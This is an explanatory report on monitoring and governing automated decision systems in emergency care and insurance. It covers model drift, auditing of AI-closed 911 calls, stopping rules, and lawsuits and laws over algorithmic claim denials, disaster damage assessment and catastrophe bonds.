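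Successful early treatment can make a correct alert look false, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) describe in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Checking outcomes after an alert therefore has the same weakness as testing on past records. An autonomous system makes this worse because it acts on every patient it flags. Clinicians should also judge whether each action was reasonable when the system took it.

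American and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect drift, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows*. The earliest sign is usually a change in the share of cases that the system flags, closes or escalates, since outcomes take longer to collect. A hospital should also check accuracy, and keep its definitions fixed because case counts depend on them. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked the second version of a sepsis model weekly for almost six months and found no drift, but in the same visits they counted 5,832 sepsis cases under one definition and 2,366 under another. If drift appears, the response is to return the system to an earlier stage and retest its threshold on recent local cases.

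### Errors carried forward and untested updates

In an agentic system, an early mistake can affect later steps. Suppose an agent in Ruth's emergency department opens the record of another patient with the same name. It finds a normal heart tracing, lowers Ruth's priority, cancels a blood test and writes a handover note. A nurse who reads the note finds no contradiction, because every entry is based on the wrong patient's record.

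Staff can spot the error when a record conflicts with its original source, such as a date of birth that differs from the one on Ruth's wristband. A missing step can also reveal the error, so the log should show each task as open until someone confirms that it is done. Besides correcting the wrong entry, staff have to stop the agent's work on Ruth, use the log to find and reverse every action that relied on the wrong record, and then look for other patients whose records have the same fault.

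A vendor's update can introduce a fault everywhere at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed the computers that installed it, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%), affecting patient records, scans and fetal monitors. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

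An update to an AI model may change its decisions while everything keeps running, which is harder to notice than a crash. In the studies at Michigan, the first sepsis model flagged about 18% of hospital stays at a threshold of 6, and the second flagged roughly the same share of visits at a threshold of 14. A hospital that installed the new version and kept the old threshold would have had many more alerts.

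To detect such a change, the organisation should run a fixed set of test cases every night and after every update. If an answer differs, it should restore the old version until the new one has passed the same tests that the old one did. The contract has to allow this and require the vendor to give notice of changes. Urgent security fixes cannot wait for weeks of silent running, so the vendor should deliver them separately from changes to the model.

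### Auditing calls that nobody complained about

Callers who die cannot complain, and their families may not know about the call. Survivors complain only if they realise that something went wrong and have the energy to pursue it. Some callers give up on the AI and drive to hospital, or stay at home and get worse, and the centre's records show only a short call that needed no dispatcher. An agency that audits only complaints could therefore see its workload fall and its complaints stay level while more people die.

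A random audit of closed calls includes these people. Suppose an AI closes 1,000 calls a day without a person's involvement, and one of them is normally a missed emergency, until a fault doubles that to two. Staff who follow up 10,000 randomly chosen closed calls should find about 10 misses at the normal rate and 20 at the doubled rate. Both numbers vary by chance, so the centre needs a cutoff. If it treats 16 or more misses as an alarm, it will detect a doubling about 84% of the time and raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

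| Closed calls followed up each day | Days to reach 10,000 | Extra emergencies missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 20 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

If each follow-up takes six minutes, checking 100 calls a day takes 10 hours of staff time daily, and the whole check takes more than three months. This is harder for smaller centres. Lake County's AVA handles about 190 calls a day, so at the same miss rate, the check would take about 52 days even if staff followed up every call. The number of calls needed is roughly 10 divided by the normal miss rate, so a system that misses an emergency in one of every 100 closed calls needs only 1,000 checks.

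These figures assume that follow-up finds every miss. If it finds only half of them, the centre needs twice as many calls. Callers who do not answer matter most, because some of them may be in hospital or dead. Staff should look for them in ambulance, hospital and death records instead of replacing them with callers who pick up.

Computers can do part of this work by matching every closed call with later 911 calls and hospital admissions. If matching finds half the misses among all 1,000 daily calls, the centre gets its answer in 20 days. It still needs the random audit to find people who never sought help again.

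### Who can stop it, and when

Some errors are too serious to wait for 16 misses. The centre in this example could write its stopping rules as follows:

- Stop the system at once if it closes a call that described obvious danger, fails a test call or starts running a version that nobody approved.
- Return it to the previous stage if the audit reaches 16 misses, or if the share of calls it closes moves by more than a fifth without a known cause.
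- Do not start it on a shift that has too few people to take over.

These rules depend on staff reporting what they see. Dispatchers mostly learn about calls that reach them, so ambulance crews and emergency departments also need a way to report patients the AI turned away, including those who came to no harm. Staff will report less if they expect to be blamed for it.

Every shift needs a named supervisor who can stop the system without asking a manager or the vendor. A different person should approve the restart, after seeing evidence that the fault is fixed. Neither person should have a target for the share of calls the AI handles.

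Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts easily because they were advisory, and nurses and physicians kept caring for patients. When an autonomous system stops, nobody makes its decisions until people take over. A supervisor facing a full queue may therefore hesitate to stop it, so the system should also allow a partial stop. For instance, the supervisor could send every caller who mentions illness or injury to a person while the AI keeps answering questions about power cuts.

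## Health insurers and payment for emergency care

When software at a health insurer wrongly denies a claim, the insurer keeps the money unless the patient appeals, whereas a call centre saves only a few minutes of staff time when its software wrongly closes a call.

### Where an insurer's decision affects an emergency

American emergency departments must examine and stabilise anyone who arrives, insured or not, and federal law bars most health plans from requiring prior authorization for emergency services. Ruth's insurer therefore has no say in whether she gets treatment for her chest pressure that night. It decides at four later points:

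- After the visit, it reviews the hospital's claim and decides whether to pay for the visit as an emergency.
- If the hospital keeps her, it may dispute whether she needed a full admission or only observation, which changes what it pays and what she owes.
- Once she is stable, it may have to approve further treatment or a transfer to another hospital.
- When she is ready to leave, it may have to approve a stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility.

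When a Medicare Advantage plan doesn't answer, the consequences differ between the last two points. These plans are private alternatives to the traditional form of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. If a hospital asks a plan to approve further care for a patient it has just stabilised, and the plan doesn't answer within an hour, the plan must pay. If the plan misses its deadline on a request for care after discharge, the request counts as denied, and the patient can appeal.

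Insurers often deny requests for care after discharge. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing facilities, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, which draws on federal inspectors' data. A patient who waits in hospital for an answer occupies a bed that someone in the emergency department may need.

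### The prudent layperson standard

If tests show that Ruth has acid reflux, her visit still counts as an emergency under American law, because the legal test depends on her symptoms, not her diagnosis. The symptoms must be severe enough that a "prudent layperson", meaning a sensible person with ordinary medical knowledge, would have good reason to fear serious harm without immediate care. Ruth's chest pressure, at age 58, easily meets this standard. The US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023), filed against the claims administrator UMR, quotes the prudent layperson definition and dates the requirement for employers' plans to at least 2011.

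Software that sorts claims by final diagnosis uses only the result, such as "reflux", and ignores the symptoms that brought the patient in. Raven and colleagues measured how misleading that can be in a 2013 *JAMA* study of 34,942 American emergency visits. Based on the final diagnosis, primary care could have treated 6.3% of the visits. But the main complaints in those visits were the same as in 88.7% of all visits. Of the patients with those complaints, only about 7% had a condition that primary care could treat, while 12.5% needed admission.

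Chou and colleagues (2018) studied a list of diagnoses that the insurer Anthem considered non-urgent. If all commercial insurers had used the list, they could have denied payment for 15.7% of adults' emergency visits. But the symptoms that led to those visits also brought in the patients in 87.9% of all adult visits, and 65.1% of that larger group received emergency-level care.

Both studies probably overstate the overlap, because they reduce each complaint to a short label. "Chest pain" covers a 20-year-old with a pulled muscle as well as Ruth, and a prudent layperson might tell them apart. Although the studies don't show that every such visit was reasonable, they show that the final diagnosis is a very poor guide to whether it was. In 2021 federal agencies told health plans that it was unlawful to deny emergency claims solely because of final diagnosis codes.

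### An automated review, step by step

UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handles claims for more than 2,100 employers' health plans. The Labor Department alleged that for about 371 of these plans, UMR decided emergency claims by checking whether the diagnosis was on one of two lists, called "True ER" and "Sudden and Severe". The table shows how a claim like Ruth's would move through the process the department described, with the hospital's coding and the outside review added.

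| Step | Who or what acts | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital turns the visit into codes | A coder, often with software | The medical record |
| UMR compares the diagnosis codes with its list | Software | The codes |
| At least one code is on the list, so UMR treats the claim as payable | Software | The codes |
| No code is on the list, so UMR denies the claim | Software | The codes |
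| UMR sends a letter with a standard reason | Software | A denial code |
| The patient phones or writes to appeal | UMR's staff | Anything the patient or hospital adds |
| The patient asks for an outside review | An independent reviewer | The medical record |

If the department was right, nobody at UMR considered Ruth's symptoms unless she appealed. The letter would have made an appeal harder because it stated only that her plan excluded the charge, without mentioning the prudent layperson standard or what evidence might change the decision. UMR also accepted informal appeals by phone but, according to the department, did not tell patients.

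The process involves no advanced AI, and better software alone wouldn't fix it if the software never receives the patient's symptoms. American hospital claim forms do have a field for the patient's reason for the visit, which a program could check first. But a code for chest pain doesn't record how bad the pain was or that it woke the patient at night.

No court ruled on these allegations. UnitedHealth settled for $20.25 million on 7 February 2025, according to Becker's *UnitedHealth to pay $20M to settle emergency claims lawsuit from Labor Department*. The settlement also covered drug-screening claims. The Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial* reports that UMR was to reprocess the claims and pay patients up to $353.22 for each emergency claim, plus a penalty equal to 10% of the payments. It adds that the Labor Department's lawyers noted that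 UMR did not necessarily agree with everything in their brief just because it did not oppose the order.

### Cigna's PxDx

A doctor's signature on an automated denial can involve very little review. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, a system that the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. The system checks whether a test or treatment is on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for denial. Former employees described doctors signing these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that signing 50 took about 10 seconds. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

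One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna denied the claim as not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because no earlier record showed a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

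Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that the claims for unpaid benefits failed because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six plaintiffs also lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their insurance claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The other three could argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members.

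A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish how PxDx worked. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. That month, both sides asked the court to make 29 October the deadline for the plaintiffs' request to represent a larger class. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

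### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict concerns care after discharge, where a denial can end treatment a patient is still receiving. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. The lead case is about Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke a leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

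The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. Internal documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, the human reviewers had a strong reason to follow the tool's projections. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions.

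In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota found that federal law displaced several of the state-law claims, but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge left open whether nH Predict decides coverage, but granted much of the plaintiffs' request for evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, what savings the company projected, and how it rewarded and disciplined the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs may learn how staff used the predictions without being able to test their accuracy.

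The same order cites a 2024 report by the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the extra denials were wrong or that the tool caused them.

Under the schedule in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. The deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum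 of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### What an insurer saves by being wrong

Let C be the size of a bill the insurer should pay, a the chance that the patient appeals, r the chance that the appeal succeeds, and k the insurer's cost of handling an appeal. A wrong denial saves the insurer, on average:

C(1 − ar) − ak

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, according to an internal document that ProPublica obtained. If every appeal succeeded and cost $300 to handle, wrongly denying claims for a $350 test like van Terheyden's would save the insurer about $318 per claim on average. It would lose money only if more than 54% of patients appealed.

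The cost of issuing a denial used to limit this incentive. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. A $300 review would use up almost all of the $318, so it was often cheaper to pay small bills without looking at them. Software removes most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, which is too little to justify the usual review but enough to make an automated denial worthwhile.

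Other rules and arrangements weaken the incentive. Federal law makes most insurers spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, which limits how much they can keep from denials. When an employer funds its own plan, as UMR's clients do, the savings go first to the employer, though an administrator may win business by keeping costs down. Courts and regulators can also impose penalties, but UMR's penalties came years after many of the denials.

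The formula leaves out harm to the patient, so an insurer that used it to set a threshold for denials would deny far too often.

### Why the share of appeals won is not the error rate

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that the tool has a "90 percent error rate". That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. These figures don't establish how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

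The invented figures below show two insurers that each deny 1,000 requests and lose 90 of 100 appeals.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong denials appealed | 90 (45%) | 90 (10%) |
| Correct denials appealed | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Share of appeals won by patients | 90% | 90% |
| True error rate of denials | 20% | 90% |

Insurer A's patients appeal mainly when they have a good case, so the share of appeals they win is much higher than the share of its denials that are wrong. The two shares are equal only if patients are equally likely to appeal right and wrong denials, as at Insurer B. The share of appeals won can also be lower than the true error rate if patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them.

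Real data leave almost as much uncertainty. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the organisations reversed 95% of those they reconsidered, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general. If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, at least 17% of all denials were wrong (0.18 × 0.95). The share could be as high as about 99%, because nobody reconsidered the 82% without an appeal, and all of those could have been wrong.

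Some reversals may also be due to new documents, so the first decision could have been reasonable given the information available at the time. But a reversal rate of 95% is too high for an insurer to dismiss, and appeals do not automatically lead to reversal. In the same month the organisations reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

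NaviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at organisations that handled requests themselves. Of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed, 97% were reversed. These figures do not measure nH Predict's errors, because they concern admission to a facility, while the lawsuit is about how long UnitedHealth paid for patients to stay.

An insurer could estimate its error rate by having independent clinicians review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. With a sample of 300 denials and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate would usually be within 5 percentage points of that rate.

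### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorization until January 2026. That month the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One private company in each state uses AI to help check requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. If a provider doesn't request authorization in advance, its claims for these services are reviewed after treatment and before payment.

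Medicare's WISeR pilot excludes emergency services, inpatient-only services and treatment where delay could put a patient at substantial risk, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. It therefore doesn't affect whether a patient like Ruth gets emergency care, but it is the most public test of AI in coverage decisions. Under the pilot, a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

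CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from denied claims, and penalises them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates (HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026)). The companies thus have much the same incentive to deny claims as an insurer. The penalty for high appeal rates protects patients only if they appeal, and most people in Medicare Advantage don't.

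Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country in a letter in *JAMA* in October 2026. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels, as reported in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that did not need authorization showed no significant change, so the pilot probably caused the fall. But the researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, so the size of the fall does not show how accurate the reviews were.

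The evidence that WISeR has delayed care is stronger. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, spent 10 hours on the road over two trips to get one injection, because he learned on the first trip that he needed approval. Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies to explain or plan corrections for problems including slow responses and technical failures, according to records described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a correction plan for missing its deadlines (HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*).

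The pilot's legal basis is also in question. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, determined in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, as reported in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu, 2026).

### The insurers' case

Insurers argue that automation gets most patients approved faster. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Software could decide many of these requests in seconds and leave clinicians more time for the rest. In a survey of 93 companies, 68% of those selling individual medical insurance said they were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorizations, compared with 12% to deny them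 (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026).

Some bills deserve scrutiny. Financial Express, citing a KFF analysis, reports that Medicare's average spending on each skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. These products accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion spent that year on the services included in WISeR. Hospitals also use AI to prepare claims, and KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that it can help them choose codes that pay more. Insurers would struggle to review every such claim by hand.

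The argument that software would make decisions more consistent is weaker. Medicare Advantage organisations' denial rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%, but software wouldn't make different insurers agree. It would apply each insurer's rule to every patient in the same way, and a bad rule applied consistently, such as UMR's diagnosis lists, harms everyone it covers.

Insurers have not published evidence that their AI makes better decisions. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) found little concrete evidence of how well these tools work, and many insurers don't document their models' accuracy. Software trained on an insurer's past decisions can also repeat that insurer's wrongful denials. Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of being "wrongfully vilified" but have not shared the data that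 would support them.

### State laws

KFF and the Kansas researchers describe four quite different approaches:

| State | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| California | Only a licensed physician or other competent clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Software must consider the patient's own history, and regulators may inspect it. |
| Texas | AI may not make a medical-necessity denial. Insurers may use it for administrative support and to detect fraud, and the state may inspect it at any time. |
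| Colorado | Insurance rules on outside data and predictive models, first written for life insurers, extend to health insurers from October 2025. They focus on governance and reporting. |
| Washington | Insurers must apply AI fairly and may not use it to discriminate, directly or indirectly. |

California's and Texas's laws deal most directly with who signs a denial. Colorado's insurance rules and Washington's fairness requirement could reveal that a tool treats some groups worse, which a doctor reading one file at a time would miss. None of the four is enough by itself for a regulator to determine how many denials are wrong.

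These laws also leave large gaps. Most American workers with insurance from an employer belong to plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law exempts those plans, which included UMR's clients, from most state insurance rules. The state laws also mostly cover decisions about medical necessity, and may not apply when an insurer denies a claim because the plan excludes the service. UMR gave that reason in its letters about emergency visits. The Trump administration has also proposed that Congress override many state AI laws. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage do require a qualified professional to review medical-necessity denials and consider the individual patient.

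### When the human review takes a second

Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the "sole basis" for denying care as medically unnecessary, and several other states have similar rules. These rules may change little, because an insurer can have a doctor sign each denial after almost no review. ProPublica reported that doctors using Cigna's PxDx system spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case and did not open the patient's file. Because a doctor signed each denial, Cigna could argue that software was never the sole basis.

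A stricter requirement for a human decision isn't enough either. California already reserved these decisions for licensed clinicians when PxDx was in use, and the plaintiffs allege that Cigna broke that law, according to NFP, an insurance broker. Courthouse News reported that the judge wrote that letting an algorithm decide so long as a medical director "pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. His reasoning concerns the wording of Cigna's plans, so it doesn't settle what "sole basis" means in another state's statute.

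Arizona comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring a clinician to review each case independently before an insurer denies a claim. Real review would take far more staff. Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 70 doctors working full-time for two months. To avoid that cost, an insurer might well pay more of the small claims.

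A regulator can use an insurer's records to check whether doctors are really reviewing the denials that software proposes. The records should show whether the reviewer opened the medical record, how long they spent on it, and how often they rejected a proposed denial. If reviewers almost never disagree with the software but 95% of appealed denials are overturned, the reviewers are adding little. Tests with planted errors would show this sooner, and could also reveal automation bias in reviewers who do spend time on each case.

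### Automatic approval and human denial

Mello and colleagues want insurers to let AI approve straightforward requests and leave everything else to a medical professional. They would also bar AI from summarising the file or recommending a denial, so that the reviewer judges independently. This limits the harm the software can do, because a wrong automatic approval costs money, whereas a wrong denial can keep a patient from getting care.

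Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims and uses software that can approve claims but not deny them. If the software approves 930 and a clinician spends 15 minutes on each of the other 70, the review takes 17.5 hours, compared with 250 hours for a clinician to review all 1,000.

The software still influences the denials. A reviewer who sees only the claims it did not approve knows that something about each one looked doubtful, and may start out inclined to deny it. The insurer could counter this by mixing in unmarked claims that the software would have approved, and would also learn how often its reviewers deny such claims.

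Delay is a more serious weakness. Cohere Health, which runs WISeR in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that officials estimated only 62% of requests there were approved at the first attempt. Some of the other 38% may have been incomplete or unjustified, since the pilot targets doubtful services. But a patient whose request waits two weeks for a person to review it goes without treatment for that time, even if no machine denied it. An insurer that automates only approvals therefore needs enough clinicians to review the remaining requests, and a rule that urgent requests count as approved if nobody answers in time, like the one-hour rule for Medicare Advantage patients whom a hospital has just stabilised.

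Emergency visits suit this design better than most claims because the treatment is already over. Software could approve Ruth's visit as soon as it found chest pain listed as her reason for coming, whatever the final diagnosis. If it found only a minor complaint, a clinician would read the triage nurse's notes before denying anything. Some hospitals might learn to write "chest pain" on every claim, so the insurer would need to check a random sample against the medical records and recover the money from hospitals that had misreported. Ruth would not get a bill while the insurer and the hospital settled a dispute.

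## Insurers in disasters and medical evacuations

A health insurer reviews Ruth's emergency department visit after her treatment is over, but other insurers decide while people are still waiting for money or help. A family may need a payment before it can hire a roofer, a government may need cash to reopen hospitals after a hurricane, and a patient in a small hospital abroad may need approval before an air ambulance takes off. If an insurer wrongly refuses a roof claim, paying later can repair much of the harm, but a late approval cannot help a patient who has already died waiting for a flight.

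### How software assesses storm damage

Suppose a windstorm damages Ruth's roof. A fully automated claim would go through five steps:

1. The software matches her address to the outline of a building on a map.
2. It compares aerial images from before and after the storm, adds any photographs Ruth has sent, and rates the damage.
3. It estimates the cost of repairs.
4. It checks whether her policy covers the cause of the damage, and how much of the cost she must pay herself.
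5. It pays the claim, denies it, or refers it to an adjuster, the person who assesses losses for an insurer.

Many insurers automate only some of this. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes insurers using before-and-after images to gauge damage across large areas and send adjusters to the worst-hit properties first. The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) cites a survey of 194 American home insurers in which 70% used AI or planned to, but that figure doesn't show how many let it decide claims. Lemonade, which sells home and renters' insurance, told investors in 2020 that its software handled about a third of claims from start to finish, including some that the software declined. After public criticism in 2021, the company said it did not let AI reject claims automatically.

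Some detailed accuracy figures come from a damage assessment system that Texas A&M University built for emergency managers, not insurers. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) trained eight models on drone images from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others. The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for five damage categories. Each category's score combines the share of buildings in that category that the model found with the share of its labels for that category that were right.

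After Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the model rated 415 buildings in 18 minutes. Researchers checked every rating before emergency managers saw it. The model did much worse when building outlines did not line up with the images, which is a failure at the first of the five steps. Similarly, DroneXL (2026) reports that State Farm declined to renew a Texas homeowner's policy based on images of the wrong house, and agreed to renew it only after the state intervened. The same mistake could lead an insurer to wrongly deny a claim.

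Better software can't recover damage that an image doesn't show. For *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), people rated 15,814 buildings after three hurricanes, using both satellite and drone images. The two ratings differed for 29% of the buildings, and the satellite ratings under-reported damage by at least 20% compared with the drone ratings. Nobody checked either set against ground inspections, so both may be wrong, especially about flooding, which can ruin a house without changing its roof. The paper also reports that in Lake Charles, Louisiana, after Hurricane Laura, people misread drone images and their errors led to the demolition of repairable houses.

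An aerial image also seldom shows what caused the damage. Standard American home policies cover wind damage but exclude flood damage, and a picture of a wrecked house doesn't show whether the wind tore off the roof before the water arrived. Insurers and homeowners fought over that question in court for years after Hurricane Katrina.

David Heathcote, a former military imagery analyst, told Insurance Business that an analyst who was wrong 20% of the time would lose the job (*AI-powered catastrophe assessment tools would get a human analyst fired*). Heathcote's employer sells damage assessments to insurers, and his remark is an opinion about the market rather than a measurement. A 20% error rate may be acceptable for choosing which street an adjuster visits first, because the adjuster will correct the mistakes, but it is far too high for refusing claims.

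Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in 2022, a Black homeowner with hail damage alleged that the insurer's fraud-detection software subjected Black customers' claims to more checks and longer delays. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed part of the case in 2023 and let a claim under the Fair Housing Act continue. If the allegation is right, software that never denies a claim can still harm people by referring their claims for extra checks.

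### Florida's failed bill

Florida's House Bill 527 would have required a person to decide insurance claim denials. It passed the House by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026 but died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026). House staff had noted in February that the state's insurance code did not regulate insurers' use of AI, and the bill's failure left that unchanged. Associated Industries of Florida, a business group, opposed the bill, according to its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026). Insurers argued that AI makes them more efficient and that they remain legally responsible for claims either way, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. Many other states have adopted a model bulletin from the national association of insurance regulators, which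 expects insurers to govern and document their AI but doesn't require a person to decide each denial.

The Florida bill was stricter than a ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. It would have required a qualified person to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI, and to check the AI's output, before the insurer denied a claim or reduced a payment. The insurer would have had to record who decided and when.

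The ban still had gaps. In the last version, the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), it mentions only AI and machine learning, whereas the version that a House subcommittee approved in December 2025 also covered "algorithms". A fixed list like the one UMR allegedly used for emergency claims might therefore have escaped the ban. Low estimates are a bigger problem. If software values the damage to Ruth's roof at $12,000 when repairs cost $30,000, the insurer could pay the $12,000 and argue that it had neither denied the claim nor reduced a payment.

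### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

Parametric insurance pays when a measured quantity, such as wind speed or air pressure, crosses a limit fixed in the contract. The trigger is a simple rule, not AI, but insurers have used such rules since the 1990s to settle claims without anyone assessing the damage. CCRIF, which insures Caribbean and Central American governments, has made 82 payouts totaling $483 million since 2007.

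The World Bank issued a catastrophe bond for Jamaica in 2024. Investors put up $150 million, and Jamaica paid a premium for the cover. A grid of 19 boxes covered the island and the surrounding sea, each with a limit for central pressure. This is the air pressure at the middle of a storm, and it is lower in stronger hurricanes. If a storm's central pressure was at or below a box's limit when it crossed that box, Jamaica would receive between 30% and 100% of the money, depending on how low the pressure was, and the investors would lose that amount.

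Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, but the country's catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's central pressure was not low enough. The pressure was about 959 millibars when the storm was closest, and the bond's limits for the two geographic boxes it crossed were 950 and 940, according to an early analysis in Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

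Hurricane Melissa crossed Jamaica on 28 October 2025 and killed 45 people. *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* (Bello, Hori and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $12.23 billion, or 56.7% of the country's 2024 GDP according to the Jamaica Observer (2026). The bond paid in full this time.

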